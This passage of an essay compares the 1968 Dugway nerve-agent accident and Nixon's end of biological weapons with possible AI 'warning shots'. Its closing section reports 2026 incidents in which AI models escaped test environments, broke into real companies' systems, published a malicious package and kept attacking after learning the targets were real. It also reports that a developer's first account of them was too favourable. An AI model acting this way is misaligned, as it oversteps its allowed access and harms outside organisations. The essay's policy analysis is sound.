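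James Revill, in *"Muddling Through" in the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2018), gives more weight to diplomacy and suggests that Nixon may also have wanted to draw attention away from the Vietnam War. The British draft made it easier to separate the two classes of weapon. But Spiers described it in October as a low priority, and the officials at that meeting mostly discussed it as something the United States might support if it had already decided to give up the weapons.

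David Goldman's *The Generals and the Germs* (2009) examines how the Army's leadership handled the review. Military resistance was weak, perhaps partly because the Joint Chiefs cared more about keeping lethal chemical weapons than biological ones. In the minutes, Vannoy says the Chiefs would fight to keep lethal chemical weapons but does not use such strong language about biological ones. Wheeler's brief defence on 18 November is consistent with these priorities.

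The conservative Capital Research Center makes the strongest claim for the accident's influence, writing that the sheep deaths mattered more than any other event. The group also denies that VX killed the sheep, so its account would mean that the country gave up an important weapon because of a false accusation. The papers from the review do not support its claim about the accident's influence.

One scientist, the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Joshua Lederberg, did directly connect Skull Valley with biological weapons. He did so in a signed, undated page, now in the US National Library of Medicine, that was apparently addressed to Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin. He must have written it after March 1968, because he calls the Skull Valley incident a "clear warning" about field tests of chemical agents. He adds that secrecy had kept people from thinking about unexpected hazards and had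 helped the Army cover up its mistakes. With germs, he writes, "no release is a minor one". He argues that a single particle inhaled hundreds of miles away could start an epidemic, and that nobody might ever be able to prove where it had come from. Spores could also lie dormant for years or infect wild animals before they reached people.

The Dugway accident involved a chemical weapon, but it could count as evidence against biological weapons because a contagious agent could have kept spreading, whereas VX broke down after killing the animals it reached. This argument applies more to open-air tests than to possessing the weapons, and there is no sign that Nixon's advisers used it. They did worry that biological weapons were hard to control, but they were thinking of wartime attacks.

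### How well the restraint held

The military destroyed its biological stocks in the early 1970s. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. Nixon had meant his announcement to clear the way for the Geneva Protocol and a treaty on biological weapons, but according to the Office of the Historian, the Senate approved neither during his first term. The United States ratified the protocol and the convention in 1975.

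The convention has no system of inspections. Vannoy had already said in October 1969 that without inspections on the ground the United States could not tell whether another country was able to produce biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, and in 1994 a team led by Meselson published work tracing the outbreak to the site. The Sverdlovsk leak was much worse than the Utah accident, but the Soviet programme continued. The government controlled the evidence and had no independent press or legislature to answer to.

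The United States did not rebuild its biological arsenal in response to Soviet cheating, probably in part because Nixon's advisers had never made the decision to give up these weapons depend on Soviet compliance. They had concluded that biological weapons would be a poor way to retaliate even after a biological attack.

The restraint on chemical weapons was weaker. Congress continued to limit how the military could test, move and dispose of them. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), one of the yearly reviews that Nixon had ordered, also mentions a Senate vote to deny funds for bringing the Okinawa weapons to the United States. But these measures left the stockpile in place. Production of new chemical weapons had stopped by the 1969 review, pending the development of binary weapons, and resumed in 1987 after President Reagan persuaded Congress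 to fund them. According to Mauroni, Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, cancelled the programme in expectation of a global treaty. The treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, required its members to destroy their stocks. The United States finished doing so in July 2023, when workers at an Army depot in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket filled with sarin.

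## The argument that an AI accident could do the same

Few people have explicitly used Dugway as a lesson for AI. The fullest version of the argument, from 2021, is mainly about Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. It describes the sheep deaths as the most important of several mishaps that led to the renunciation. On this account, the mishaps created public pressure, scientists then persuaded officials that the country could do without the weapons, and neither would have been enough alone. The lesson is mainly for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, but the same reasoning would apply to other dangerous technologies.

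Dugway is missing from two surveys where one might expect to find it. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes more than a dozen technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned, but mentions biological weapons programmes only in passing. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023) lists a dozen events that activists have used to argue for controls on a technology, and none involves chemical weapons.

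The general idea, that governments have historically regulated only after major disasters, is more common. It appears in *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023), an article about deaths that machines have caused.

### Two versions of the argument

In the strong version, a visible accident is enough:

1. An AI system will cause visible harm, well short of a catastrophe, while there is still time to act.
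2. The public will learn that AI caused the harm.
3. Public pressure will then force governments to restrain the development of dangerous AI.

The weak version gives the accident a smaller role:

1. An AI accident will draw attention to a danger that the public and politicians had neglected.
2. Governments will then review the technology, but the accident will not settle what they decide.
3. They will choose restraint if experts they trust have already shown that the cost is acceptable, and if somebody has a workable policy ready.

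The record of 1969 supports the weak version. Live testing continued for more than a year after the Army largely conceded its involvement. Nixon then gave up biological weapons, which most of his advisers did not value, but kept chemical weapons, the kind that had killed the sheep. Section 409 fits the strong version better because it dealt with open-air testing itself, but it passed only after McIntyre drafted a moderate amendment and the Secretary of Defense accepted it.

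The weak version is harder to apply to AI because of its third premise, that restraint required little sacrifice in 1969. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed past attempts to limit weapons and concluded that military value matters most in whether states want a limit. They note that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, but caution against concluding that states never restrict useful ones. They think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible because the technology has so many civilian uses, but that states might agree to limit specific applications.

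Autonomous weapons are one candidate for restraint, but armies already value robots in combat. Ukraine's General Staff credits them with reducing casualties among its personnel by up to 30 percent. Scientists told Nixon that germ weapons were useless, but no adviser could credibly tell a president the same about AI in general. Experts would have to argue something else, for example that some kinds of AI system endanger the country that builds them, or that safer systems could provide most of the benefits.

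### Dugway as a warning shot

In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of AI more intelligent than all humans proposed eight criteria for judging whether a warning shot will lead to effective action. They applied the criteria to possible AI disasters and did not consider Dugway, so the grades in this table are not theirs.

| Criterion | What it requires | Grade for Dugway | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
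| Likely | The event is plausible | Pass | Dugway's staff had already run more than a hundred spray trials with nerve agents |
| Timely | It comes early enough for a preventive response | Pass | Congress and the president could still act before a larger disaster |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Pass | Thousands of animals died, though it took the NBC film to show this to a national audience |
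| Sudden | The harm happens over a short period | Pass | Most of the sheep fell ill within days |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider | Pass | Few members of Congress knew much about the weapons |
| Attributed | People believe that the technology caused the harm | Pass | Senator Moss released the test summary eight days after the test |
| Backlash | It turns people against the technology and does not increase demand for it | Uncertain | Utah officials feared losing the base, and the Pentagon pursued safer nerve agent weapons |
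| Response available | A legitimate policy is ready and has well-placed advocates | Fail in 1968, pass in 1969 | The 1968 safety review produced rules for further tests, while in 1969 McIntyre had an amendment and Laird's support |

Most of these passes were in place by April 1968, but the accident did not yet have a national audience, and there was still no policy the Pentagon could accept.

Attribution also depended on luck. If Moss's press assistant had withdrawn the test summary, the Army might have kept up its denial much longer.

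The researchers who proposed the criteria conclude that an effective AI warning shot may well never come, and that governments should not wait for one. They expect that a pandemic started with AI's help would make a strong impression, but investigators might never establish that AI had played a part, and governments might respond by using more AI to fight disease. An attack on power or water supplies would be easier to trace, but people have heard warnings about such attacks for years, and AI companies would offer their products as the defence. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, also dismisses the hope that small disasters will win over the public, calling it a "fantasy of easy, free support".

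### Whether governments would respond to the right danger

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a near shutdown of AI research if journalists could blame millions of deaths on an AI company. Some people doubt that an AI disaster would change much, because Covid killed millions and governments still neglect pandemics. The writer argues that Covid was a natural disaster with no industry to blame, and that a better comparison is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. That accident did not conclusively kill anyone but, in the writer's view, it led to rules that made new American nuclear plants uneconomic.

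AI Impacts describes the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure and notes that no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades. The accident doesn't fully explain that halt, because safety rules were already getting stricter and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. Like the Dugway sheep kill, the accident happened when the programme was already in some political trouble.

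The group's list does support one of the writer's points, that the amount of harm is a poor guide to the response. Covid may have come from a laboratory, but that possibility has not led to any significant change in policy. The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left syphilis untreated in hundreds of black men, harmed far fewer people but contributed to a 1974 law on medical research. One difference is that everyone knew who was responsible for Tuskegee.

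Readers of the LessWrong post raised two objections that also apply to Dugway. One pointed out that the rules after Three Mile Island restricted civilian nuclear power but left military uses largely alone. An AI accident might likewise stop the public from buying powerful chips while the leading companies carried on. Section 409 was similarly narrow, since it restricted open-air tests but left the chemical stockpile in place. Another reader expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation but doubted that a small one would, and thought small ones were more likely. The post does not really answer this objection, because its main prediction is about an accident that kills millions. Dugway is some evidence that a small accident can lead to restrictions, but only when many other factors also contribute.

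Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, are more worried that people would respond to an accident in the wrong way. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement from August 2025, they write that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive and learn from. Any survivable accident would therefore come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say they had to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics. Officials reasoned similarly in 1969, when they treated the nerve agent accidents as a reason to develop binary weapons.

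But a misdirected response can also favour restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. They think well-prepared politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. AI Impacts gives the milder example of mad cow disease, which had little to do with genetically modified crops but helped turn Europeans against them. Similarly, the Dugway accident involved a chemical weapon but helped start the review that ended the biological programme. In each case, somebody had wanted the eventual policy before the shock, which again supports the weak version of the argument.

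Maas identifies three features that helped countries give up technologies in the past: a single institution controlled the technology, its development was long and uncertain with no profitable uses along the way, and the public disliked it. He considers them weaker or absent for AI. Biological weapons fitted the pattern well in 1969. The military ran the programme, no company was selling the product to consumers, and few people outside the military wanted it, so Nixon could end the programme with an order. AI companies in several countries compete and earn money from each new model, so no single leader could stop them all.

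Even so, Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they forget technologies that nobody built. By his count, countries considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He has also gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more analysis. In his published survey, he attributes restraint to causes such as cost, treaties, rivalry between institutions and concern about risks, and does not trace any case to an accident. Waiting for an accident may therefore not be the most promising route to restraint.

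### The AI incidents of 2026

A partial test of the argument began in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed test environment, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. CNN and the Indian Express later reported similar cases at Meta and Google.

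Anthropic's models had been doing hacking exercises in which they had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computer. Their instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

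Nobody appears to have publicly compared these incidents with Dugway. They differ most obviously in disclosure. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the three cases by the next day and started notifying the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The Army kept denying responsibility until Senator Moss published the test summary.

However, Anthropic's first account was also too favourable to the company. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. It said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic wrote that these claims had been too strong. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clues that the targets were real, and the model kept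 attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blamed the model's biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

The correction matters because the remedy depends on the cause. If the only problem was a misconfigured network, the company could close the connection and carry on, much as the Army could have replaced a slow valve and resumed spraying. If the models are reckless, there is a stronger case for slowing their development. A separate incident also suggests recklessness. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, which no misconfiguration can explain.

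Outsiders still depend heavily on Anthropic for evidence. The company published the record of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to give METR, an independent AI evaluator, access to its transcripts and employees. The Army was less open in 1968, but the federal scientists in Atlanta could collect their own samples of snow and grass, while METR has to work with records that Anthropic holds.

By the eight criteria, the incidents do well on attribution but badly on making an impression, because stolen credentials are much harder to show on film than dead sheep. They did alarm people inside the industry, whereas most of the pressure in the Dugway case came from outside the Army. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma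 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the incidents also prompted an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary.

The clearest act of restraint since then is Anthropic's. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", so by his account an accident did not prompt this restraint. The incidents may have contributed indirectly, because in September Anthropic had cited the difficulty of predicting such behaviour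 before release as a reason to support slower development.

The delay is also much shorter than some critics want. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) welcomed his announcement but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate such an agreement.

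The European Commission may take stronger action. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

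The EU's AI Act was already law when the incidents came to light, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. After Dugway, Congress took twenty months to write Section 409. But Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the break-ins happened during testing. Section 409 didn't have this gap because Congress wrote it for tests.

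It is too early to say the incidents have failed as a warning. At the same point after the sheep deaths, in the summer of 1968, the Army had not yet paid the ranchers, and the NBC film was half a year away. But AI developers may not have as much time. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If governments took twenty months to respond to the incidents of July 2026, their rules would arrive in March 2028, when companies would probably be training much more capable models.
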